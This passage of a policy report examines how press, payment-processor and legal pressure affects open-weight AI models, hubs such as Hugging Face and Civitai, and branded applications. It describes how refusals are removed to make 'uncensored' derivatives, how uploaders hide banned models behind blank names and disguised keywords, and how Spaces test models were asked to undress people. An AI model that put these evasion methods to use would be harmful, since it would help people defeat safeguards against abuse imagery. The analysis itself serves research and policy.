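| Copies of those models, 2025–26 | Hugging Face | It deleted some of the files that journalists reported | Many similar files |
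| A model advertised for cyberattacks, 2026 | Hugging Face | It removed the model | Other models advertised the same way |

### GPT-4chan and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from the forum 4chan and then used to post there (The Gradient, 2022). The model wrote more than 30,000 posts, and Kilcher also published its weights on Hugging Face. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, a user called KCramer asked why he had let it post unfiltered. A doctor in the discussion added that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed teenagers to such content without their knowledge. Kilcher challenged her to name a harm that this model made possible and other free models did not.

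Hugging Face restricted the model in stages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model available for research, with warnings and without the widget that let visitors try it in a browser. After more complaints, the company quickly released a feature for restricting access, then blocked all downloads. In *Conditions for availability*, a second discussion on the model's page, staff said the block would be indefinite because they knew of no licence or access check that would limit the model to researchers. On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it.

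More than 1,000 users had downloaded the model by the time of the block, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Other people put copies on other sites and announced them in the discussion. A Californian company later wrote there that it would keep backups of models that hubs might find controversial, so the block prompted some extra copying. Kilcher's cooperation with Hugging Face made no difference to the copies. He told the company that he would accept almost any condition it set, although he objected to a ban on all experiments with people.

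Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a less clear case. Runway, a company that had helped develop the image generator, published this version in October 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection of web images from which its training data was drawn contained child sexual abuse material. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless safeguards had been added. Runway took down its official Hugging Face page in late August 2024 without publicly explaining why, so it is unclear whether the report played a part. Other users' copies stayed online, some of them on Hugging Face.

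The model remained widely used as a starting point for derivatives. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models that advertise a purpose which at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947 by the end of May 2026, counting copies and versions separately. Of these, 4,812 were based on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, the second most common family. That count includes models from before the takedown and doesn't separate version 1.5 from the others. It shows that many derivatives remained available after the takedown, but not whether people still make new ones at the old rate.

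### Civitai and the payment processors

In 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, came closer than any other hub to providing a natural experiment. It had always been easy to browse. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes its large thumbnails of the pictures each model produces and quotes users who found it much more convenient than Hugging Face.

Many of the files on Civitai are adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust an image generator to draw a particular style, object or person. The number of adapters and other models for making deepfakes rose sharply when Flux, a better open-weight generator, came out in August 2024, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found that 33,804 (15%) were labeled as reproducing a real person. Most such models depict women.

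The press had criticized Civitai for years. In November 2023, 404 Media reported that the site profited from nonconsensual AI pornography and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it. Eighteen months later, Civitai still hosted models of real people. It stopped hosting them after pressure from payment processors that did not want to be associated with such material, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites another 404 Media report whose headline suggests that one card processor cut the site off. Press criticism alone doesn't seem to have been enough. It may have worked through the processors, which had their own reputations to protect and could stop Civitai's income.

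Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and announced in May that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders "a short period of time" before deletion. It then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to a list compiled by Wagner and Cetinic. Their survey found only 33,804, perhaps because it was done earlier or because some models had no label.

The ban was a blunt rule. It also covered two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire.

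Users had started copying models before the deletions. Wang and colleagues found that an archive site added a large batch of Civitai's models on 24 April, the day after the first rule change. Their percentages imply at least 570 models that day. This looks more like making backups than the migration they call it, since the number of new models of the kinds they studied hardly changed on Civitai (451 in April and 446 in May). Only about 4% of the models in their study reproduced real people, so the steady number is weak evidence about the ban on such models.

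Volunteers organised a separate effort in a chat group in early May. By July they had reposted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted. That is a minimum, because it includes only the copies that the reporter found on one site. The copies had uninformative names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity did not find them. The volunteers ran an index that identified each model and showed sample pictures, which restored much of Civitai's convenience for people who knew about it.

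Pressure on payments did not affect these volunteers because they gave the files away, but it could still affect people who sell models. Wang and colleagues describe one commercial operation that had posted 668 models on three platforms to advertise custom work and had completed 914 commissions.

### Forums and file-sharing services

In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the trade had moved to forums by analysing 282,154 comments from 4chan threads on sexual deepfakes, posted between 9 June and 21 November 2025. Mentions of models, adapters and similar resources rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpreted as possible displacement from Civitai.

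The evidence for this is weak. The data start after the ban, so there is no earlier level for comparison. June has only 22 days of data, so a monthly chart would put July about 40% above June even if the daily number had stayed the same. Many people also learned where the copies were from 404 Media's July report, which might have started conversations by itself.

It is clearer where people exchanged files. File-sharing services came up 4,014 times and model hubs 1,730 times. Some long-standing members also said they kept their most extreme material for private groups on an encrypted messaging app. A hub can delete files after a complaint, but outsiders can't see what a private group shares, so they can't complain about it.

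These forums were a poor replacement for anyone who wanted quick results. Of 17,702 requests for an image, only 62 got a reply that supplied anything. Software labelled the comments and was only moderately accurate at this kind of label, so the true number could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny share of requests. Some members learned to make images themselves. Among 71 named users who went from other activities to posting images, 40 had first been in contact with someone who taught or shared tools. The ban may therefore have stopped many casual users while pushing a smaller group to learn skills that no hub can take away, although nobody knows how many would have learned them anyway.

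### What Hugging Face did with the copies

Hugging Face had reason to care about the reposted models, because it presents itself as an ethical company and several of its senior staff wrote in Teen Vogue in 2024 that deepfake pornography must end. But its content policy, unlike Civitai's new rule, did not mention models of real people. It prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, so a model that could draw an actress was acceptable until somebody showed that it was for pornography.

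Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there more than a week later, including one explicitly for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. Transformer sent the company a list of URLs, and by 24 July 2025 Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the files. A spokeswoman asked people to report any others.

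Transformer checked again in June 2026 and found that the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. But one user was offering more than a dozen tools for making nude images of people in and around American politics, including sitting members of Congress and a former cabinet official. Tools aimed at famous entertainers were also still available.

Hugging Face was apparently deleting little beyond what journalists reported. It could probably have found many more of the copies itself. Wang and colleagues followed the links on the archive site and reached 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Most of the folders had no description. A hub can also recognise a known file from its hash, a short code computed from the contents, and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included hashes. Changing the file slightly would defeat this check, but uploaders who copy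 thousands of files in batches may not bother unless the hub starts checking.

The criticism doesn't seem to have hurt the company's business. In the same month, Delangue announced that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts small web applications, called Spaces, that let visitors use a model in their browser. Users write most of them, but they run on the company's platform, so Hugging Face can withdraw a Space for everyone at once, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o.

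In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Of these, only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The researchers then asked each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photo. Seven did so in response to a plain request.

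For the third test, the researchers put up a handful of unadvertised image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7%, or about 50 requests, concerned a minor.

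Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum because they hadn't presented the Spaces as sexual. But the figure could be too high for image-editing Spaces in general, because people with sexual requests may try one tool after another when some refuse, which would make them more likely to reach a new and unknown one. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. Even half that share would be a serious problem for a company whose policy prohibits such use.

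Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, whereas the Civitai ban removed adapters that each reproduced one individual, usually someone famous. By 2026 the more accessible way to make these images was a general image editor, which needs only a photo and so works on a classmate or a colleague. A rule against models of particular people doesn't affect such editors.

Political pressure followed within two days. Senator Margaret Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue in a letter dated 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She wrote that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said that it was working on the problem. The company had also reportedly said that, for technical reasons, it couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and Hassan asked whether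 it had tried to do so.

The technical claim is plausible for a platform with 1.5 million Spaces that run code by many different people, but less convincing for the few hundred most popular Spaces. The company could require the developers of those Spaces to add an output check, and a standard one already exists for Stable Diffusion.

### The sale to Nvidia and the cyberattack model

Five weeks after Hassan's letter, Nvidia's chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the company had agreed to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion. He promised it would remain open to models from every developer. Nvidia expects to close the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. In a securities filing, Nvidia also committed to letting users upload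 and download models of their choice, consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices.

Nvidia has far more customers and political interests than Hugging Face, so critics will have more to threaten, and a scandal about a file on the hub could become one about Nvidia. But the company has now promised openness in public and in a filing, and anyone whose model is removed can quote that promise. The hub's existing practices include a content policy, so the commitment probably leaves room for moderation. The hub now permits uncensored derivatives, and a ban on all of them would be harder to reconcile with the commitment.

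In October 2026, about a month after the announcement, Hugging Face removed the model advertised for cyberattacks. The hub's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and this model was named for such a purpose. In November, Stokel-Walker found other models on the hub whose makers also advertised them for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed the first model and left the others.

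Rules about what a model is designed for depend heavily on how its maker describes it. If the hub enforced this rule consistently, a maker could comply by renaming the model without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues found makers of banned image models disguising the words that moderators look for, and the volunteers who reposted Civitai's models used blank descriptions. Such pressure may therefore be more effective at removing a model's advertising than at changing its behaviour. Removing the advertising still has some value, because a novice who can't tell what a file does is less likely to use it.

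### Higher costs or displacement

These cases support two readings. Pressure may pass to the nearest intermediary with a brand and make the material harder to get at each step. Or it may only displace the material, as when users move out of reach in the selection model, and leave total use about the same.

Wang and colleagues' headline figures are weaker evidence of displacement than they seem. They report that 41% of the models they found were copies that hubs had made from other hubs. Most of those copies were on the archive site, where every model counts as a copy. Without that site, 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 models were copies, or 9%. They also report that about 12% of the models were still accessible after a ban on the original hub. That is a share of the models they found, and a model that disappeared completely could never have entered their collection, so the share of banned models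 that survived could be almost anything.

Some makers also object to having their models copied. Four developers put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models so that strictly moderated platforms might review or delete any copies posted there.

The best evidence that models of real people have become harder to get is how few the same search found. It found 935 across all eight hubs in May 2026, although Civitai alone had deleted at least 50,000 a year before. The search used general terms, so it would have missed a file labelled only with a celebrity's name, and nobody ran it before the ban. But a newcomer who types similar words into a hub today will find little compared with what Civitai once displayed in thumbnails.

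The drop in use depends on which models survived and how easily people can find them. Suppose volunteers saved a tenth of the banned models. If they chose at random and each copy gets a fifth of the original's downloads, use drops to 2% of its earlier level. If they saved the most popular tenth, which had made up 70% of downloads, and users find the copies as easily as before, use drops only to 70%. The known facts are compatible with both cases.

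A researcher could use Wagner and Cetinic's list to narrow this down by looking up the hash of every deleted model on the main hubs, recording which ones survive, and comparing their downloads with the totals from before the ban. Adapters for fictional characters, which Civitai continued to allow, would serve as a comparison group, since new generators and changes in fashion affect them too. This would help separate the ban's effects from those of other events, though not from those of the federal law on publishing intimate images that the United States passed in the same month. Forum posts from before May 2025 would show whether the July increase was unusual.

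For now, it seems more likely that pressure made celebrity models harder for casual users to get, and that the organised groups who saved them moved elsewhere. Neither explanation covers the people who switched to general image editors. Measuring that shift would require knowing how many undressing tools Hugging Face has found, how many it has removed and how soon new ones appeared. Hassan asked the company for the first two numbers.

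## Cases of pressure on branded applications built on open-weight models

Most people who use an open-weight model do so through an app or website, without ever downloading the model and often without knowing which one it is. Critics who can do nothing about the weights can still pressure the company that runs the app.

### Why an application has more to lose than a file

People use open-weight models through applications partly because of hardware. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. Compressed to 4 bits each, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Smaller models fit on a laptop, but installing one is still more trouble than opening a website. Many people also use a model without seeking one out. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, and a customer asking it for a refund probably doesn't care which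 model it runs on.

Reputational pressure can reach a branded application in most of the ways that it can't reach an anonymous copy of a model. The application's users all see the model's behaviour under one product name and can complain about it by that name. The company usually relies on payment processors to take cards, and if it has a phone app, Apple and Google can remove it from their stores. The company also controls the copy of the model that it runs, so a change reaches all its users at once, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did. The change doesn't affect other applications that run the same weights.

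### What uncensored applications run on

Lin and colleagues studied the kind of application most likely to attract blame. They began with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and kept the 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified the models used by 65 of the 188 by reading settings pages and user discussions and monitoring network traffic. Of those 65, 52 offered at least one uncensored model. The true number among the 188 is probably well above 52, although applications that list their models openly may differ from those that don't.

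The paper's figures for the models themselves conflict, so neither of its percentages for uncensored models deserves much weight. The 32% comes from the introduction, which counts 173 uncensored models out of 543. The detailed section counts 636 models and gives 173 as the number of distinct open-source ones, of which 98, or 57%, were uncensored.

Most of these applications depend on payments. Nineteen sold subscriptions, 18 sold credits and the other 15 were free. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. A payment company that didn't want to be associated with such services could therefore hurt most of the applications, as payment processors hurt Civitai.

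At least 25 of the 98 uncensored models had licences that forbid commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications used them commercially anyway. In principle, the licence holders could object. But an application could switch to one of the other 73 models, and a licence holder who uses a pseudonym might have to reveal their identity to go to court.

The press reported that a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users offered prompts describing child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues later found that the service banned uploading such prompts and had begun to remove them, though some users rewrote theirs to get around the rules. They don't establish that the press report led to the rules. The service kept its uncensored models, so its response to pressure was at most to restrict what users could share.

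It is hard to say how much money the service stood to lose. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose users said they had paid for a membership at some point since September 2023. That many subscribers on the cheapest plan would bring in about $3,700 a month, compared with about $140,000 if half of the service's active users subscribed.

In the better-known cases, critics objected to other things:

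| Application | Main objection | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | It sends data to China | Several governments restricted it | The published weights |
| Perplexity's version of R1 | R1 censors political answers | Perplexity trained it to answer | DeepSeek's official release |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Cursor hid its Chinese base model | Cursor named the model | The base model |

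### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China and creates security vulnerabilities, and that the model behind it covertly censors information as Chinese law requires (The Japan Times, *DeepSeek poses ‘profound’ security threat, U.S. house panel claims*, 2025). An American company that runs the model's weights on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, but it still gets whatever censorship is in the weights.

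Governments acted mostly because of the risk to data. Fox News' *China's AI DeepSeek faces House probe over US data harvesting, CCP propaganda* lists Canada, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Italy among the countries that had already restricted DeepSeek. Several of these restrictions covered only government devices, as did the bans in New York, Texas and Virginia. South Korea went further and suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025. It allowed them again about two months later, after the pressure had led DeepSeek to change its privacy policy, though the app's actual handling of data may not have changed.

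The weights remained available throughout. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their cloud services within two weeks of its release. In June 2026, more than a year after the restrictions began, a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, was the most used model on OpenRouter. But some of that traffic may have gone to DeepSeek's own servers.

South Korea's later experience also suggests that an app ban does little to stop determined misuse. In autumn 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An attacker doesn't need the phone app to use such a model, because they can run the weights themselves or send requests to DeepSeek's servers.

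Perplexity, an American AI search company, dealt with the complaint about censorship in February 2025 by publishing a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that China censors. It had a commercial reason to do so, because people use its product to look things up and a stock answer about Taiwan makes the product look unreliable. Its customers and its critics wanted the same thing, as they would with Gemma's invented news articles. In this case, the freedom to alter a model made a condemned behaviour rarer. Publishing the weights also let other companies use the altered version.

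In 2026 the US government targeted DeepSeek's weights as well as its app. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July and made public on 19 October. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems come under separate rules.

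Most of the department's reasons concern the app or DeepSeek's own service, including account data, the tracking of users and the transfer of prompts to China. The department also says the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is weak evidence about a copy of the weights on an American server.

Read literally, the order would also cover a product built on Perplexity's version of R1, even though Perplexity had removed much of the censorship and such a product could keep all its data in the United States. A vendor that wants to sell to these agencies therefore has to replace a DeepSeek model rather than improve it.

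### Cursor and its undisclosed base model

Cursor, a widely used AI coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, introduced Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and presented it as its own model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, within hours a developer intercepted the traffic between Cursor and its servers and found a model name that referred to Kimi K2.5. His post received 2.6 million views.

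Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. One of its founders called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, and the company promised to name the base model next time. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company. VentureBeat notes that Cursor may still have failed at first to meet the licence's attribution requirements.

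Public embarrassment got Cursor to disclose its base model, but the developer could find the name by interception only because Cursor hadn't blocked this method at launch. Cursor had blocked it for the previous Composer model and quickly did so again. VentureBeat also argues that companies have an incentive to obscure which base models they use, particularly when the model is Chinese. If so, more criticism of Chinese models could lead some companies to conceal their use more carefully.

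Congress then took up the models' origin. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that the two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April to ask why they had chosen Chinese models. The committees later added DoorDash, the food delivery company. In their November report, they say that many American companies use Chinese models and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the report concentrates on these three companies. Based on Bartley and Child's research on anti-sweatshop campaigns, one would expect this choice of targets, since the practice was widespread and the best-known companies got the blame.

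Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". This is some evidence that political pressure can change which models an application uses, but a plan to "explore" this commits the company to very little. Anysphere might also have switched to its new owner's models without any investigation. SpaceX bought it in August, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* points out that SpaceX develops its own models, called Grok, which Cursor has helped to train.

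The objection to Composer 2 was about its origin and Cursor's silence about it, not any harmful answer. If Cursor replaces Kimi, the new model may behave better, worse or about the same. The committees argue that a developer's priorities influence how a model behaves wherever it runs, and R1's censorship supports that for political questions. It is less obvious that this matters for a model that writes code.

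Companies under pressure to drop Chinese models will presumably do so more readily once a comparable American one is available. The committees found that cost, customisation and performance were driving the use of Chinese models, and that no American open-weight model could compete at the same price. Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

Governments could also make it easier to trace which models companies use. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, in what it calls a "name and shame" campaign. Critics would then no longer need to intercept a model name to identify a Chinese model behind a product. But the reported proposal covers only Chinese models, so a company could run an uncensored derivative of an American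 model without disclosing it.

### Venice and Ajax

Cursor and Perplexity had customers who might dislike what the model said or where it came from. Venice, an American chatbot service, advertises privacy and freedom from censorship. In 2025 it commissioned an uncensored derivative of a Mistral model, and it offers the model openly to customers. Critics can easily identify who runs Venice, and the company has revenue to lose. But critics who accused its chatbot of answering questions that ChatGPT refuses would be repeating Venice's own advertising.

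Venice shows that restoring the third link requires a company to have a name and also to depend on somebody who disapproves. Card companies might disapprove, but they have less power over Venice than they had over Civitai because Venice also accepts cryptocurrency.

For comparison, Ajax is the project of a single well-known person, Felix Kjellberg, one of the most popular people on YouTube under the name PewDiePie. He announced Ajax, an uncensored derivative of a small Qwen model, around the start of October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax*, it was still unavailable to download on 2 October and had no final model card or public test results. Kjellberg had already experienced the consequences of public blame in 2017, when Disney ended its business relationship with him after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on antisemitic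 jokes in his videos.

PewDiePie's reputation didn't stop him from removing refusals from his Ajax model or from advertising that he had. But Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that he drew the line at harm to others or to oneself. On his lawyer's advice, he also described the model as "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Many pseudonymous makers of uncensored models advertise that theirs will answer anything, so being publicly known may have contributed to the limits he set.

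The difference may lie only in the description. Kjellberg planned more training and another round of removing refusals before release, which could erase any limits in the weights. The lawyer's wording may also reflect fear of a lawsuit more than fear of criticism. Kjellberg may also believe in the limits, in which case he would have set them even under a pseudonym.

Once people can download Ajax, a researcher could send the same unsafe requests to it and to several anonymous derivatives of the same Qwen model. If Ajax refused more of the requests for dangerous instructions, that would be some evidence that identity affects the weights as well as the wording. The test would cover only one maker, and anyone could alter the model again, though most of the maker's fans would probably use the published version.

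Kjellberg also says that OpenAI banned him twice while he was working on Ajax. He showed an email that gave distillation as the reason for one ban, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. His account suggests that OpenAI was enforcing this rule, and isn't evidence that it objected to an uncensored model.

### How applications can avoid the pressure

An application's operator can give in to criticism of one model by switching to another that does the same thing. This is easy for many of the applications that Lin and colleagues studied, since 41 of the 52 already used more than one model. Eighteen of them used the most popular uncensored model, and if a scandal made it unusable, their operators could choose among the thousands of others on Hugging Face. Switching is harder for Cursor, which says that about three quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 went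 into its own training on top of Kimi. Cursor would have to repeat much of that training on a new base model.

Offering a mix of models also gives some suppliers influence over an application. In 37 of the 52 applications, users could choose a closed model or one with safeguards as well as an uncensored one. The role-play service included OpenAI's GPT-4o in its more expensive memberships. OpenAI can cut off a customer that embarrasses it, but the maker of a downloaded model can't. Such a service might lose its best-paying members if it lost GPT-4o, though it could offer them an open-weight model instead.

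Applications also commonly conceal which model they run. The role-play service renamed its uncensored models, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide their origin, but users worked it out in an online discussion. The researchers couldn't identify any model for 123 of the 188 applications. Concealment protects an application from complaints about its model's licence or country of origin, but not from complaints about an answer, because the user knows which product gave it. It also prevents blame from spreading to other applications that run the same model, so each may face pressure only after a scandal of its own.

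An operator whose application gets a bad reputation can close it and open another under a new name with the same model. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, this works if a new name is easy to get. Replacing an application is harder than opening a new account on a hub, because the operator has to win back customers and find a company to process their payments. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose banks have dropped them for serious problems. The list includes the owners' names and keeps entries for five years, so a new brand with the same owner may struggle to take cards. The 15 free applications in the survey wouldn't have that problem. Checking how many of the 52 applications have since closed, and whether similar sites have appeared with the same models and owners, would show how often operators reopen under new names.

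When people run a model on their own computers, critics have no application company to blame. These users may run it in branded software such as LM Studio, but the software runs whatever file they load, and its maker can't see what they ask. Someone who loses a paid hacking service can switch to a home-built substitute, which no payment company can shut down. Lin and colleagues found such substitutes on underground forums. Many users of role-play sites would probably move to another website before trying to install anything, so pressure on applications should affect them more, provided it also reaches the other websites.

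## Laws that apply to the models themselves

A government can fine or imprison a person who posts an altered model from a throwaway account if it finds them, even though nobody can shame them. Laws can apply when someone possesses or distributes a model file, trains or alters the model, hosts it for others, or uses its output. Most existing laws apply to large developers or to harmful output. They rarely apply to the people who make and repost derivatives, except where a model produces sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented.

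### Two British offences

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two offences that apply directly to model files. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain, but the models that people had adapted to produce them were not. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders were training ordinary image generators on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports such material, found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced 128 named victims.

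The first offence is to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, a definition broad enough to include weights and adapters. The maximum sentence is five years. People charged with possession have a defence if they can prove either that someone sent them the file unasked and they didn't keep it for long, or that they had no reason to suspect what it was. Suppliers can use only the second defence, and makers can use neither.

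The ban on possession is unusual because it covers copies on private computers. Police who seize a computer for another reason could charge its owner over a model they find on it, even if the owner has deleted every image. But they would have to recognise the model. The same Act lets border officers scan devices for abuse material, which takes about 15 seconds, but the scan checks for files already in a police database, so it would miss a newly altered model.

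The second offence concerns undressing tools. Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a thing for generating fake intimate images of a person faces up to three years in prison. This part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not criminalise possession. Someone who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the pictured person's consent has a defence.

The less serious offence, which covers undressing tools, came into force first. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and this offence was among the provisions that took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence on child abuse image generators as not yet in force. It is too early to judge how courts will apply the law, because a contested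 trial over an undressing tool would probably take longer than the few months since June.

A separate law covers the images themselves. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The law applies whichever model produced the image, including the general image editors that have partly replaced adapters for particular celebrities.

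Under both offences in the *Crime and Policing Act*, a hub that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out. Directors and managers can be personally liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. A complaint that identifies a file therefore puts more pressure on a hub than a critical article does. In 2025, Hugging Face left up some of the deepfake tools that journalists reported. Doing the same now could be a crime for a hub that British courts can reach.

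British courts' jurisdiction over Hugging Face is less certain. The offences cover acts abroad by British nationals and by organisations formed under British law. They might also cover an American company that makes a file available to someone in London, but a prosecutor would have to establish that first.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, a level that models with about a billion weights typically reach.

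The provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU also need a representative inside it. A provider that releases a model as open source is exempt from the documentation duties and doesn't need a representative, but it must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

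The open-source exemption applies only if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and doesn't charge for the model. The licence must also let anyone use, modify and distribute it. A licence that forbids many uses, as Google's Gemma licence does, might not qualify.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, although this last duty has little effect once a company has published the weights.

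In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) also rejects the argument that a company's safeguards can keep a powerful model out of the category. That is sensible for open-weight models because other people can remove the safeguards.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

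If a developer uploads a model to a hub, the Commission regards the developer, not the hub, as the provider. Uploading a model for the first time counts as putting it on the market, even if downloads are free. But the Act covers only what people supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives a model away to attract customers is probably covered, while a hobbyist who publishes one for fun may not be.

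### A typical fine-tune and the one-third test

Someone who alters a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For ordinary language models, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model is trained on, counting repeats.

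Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on 15,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them twice, trains on 15 million tokens and uses about 7.2 × 10^17 operations, a millionth of the original training. Reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion tokens, or 333,000 times as many.

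A maker who doesn't know how much computing the original took, and can't estimate it, can use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations. The hobbyist's fine-tune would still need about 46,000 times as much computing to reach it.

A fine-tune of this size can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, as Hawkins and colleagues' toxicity tests on the same model showed. People who remove refusals by editing the weights directly may do hardly any training, and merging and compressing models require none. Nearly all derivatives therefore fall below the threshold.

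Cursor's Composer 2 probably exceeds the threshold of one-third of the base model's training compute. Cursor says its own training on top of Kimi took about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the threshold. The test can therefore make a well-known company, which already has a reputation to protect, responsible for its derivative while exempting thousands of pseudonymous makers. Even so, Cursor would have to document only its own changes.

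The Commission uses a relative test because the same fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. It also wanted most people to be able to adapt models without taking on providers' duties. It expects few modifications to meet the test at present, but more as people use more computing to alter models.

The one-third test may not be a strict requirement, because the Commission calls it "indicative". The underlying criterion is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could arguably change its systemic risk with almost no computing. However, the FAQ says that people who modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it mentions no route other than the one-third test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's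 Court of Justice can settle the question.

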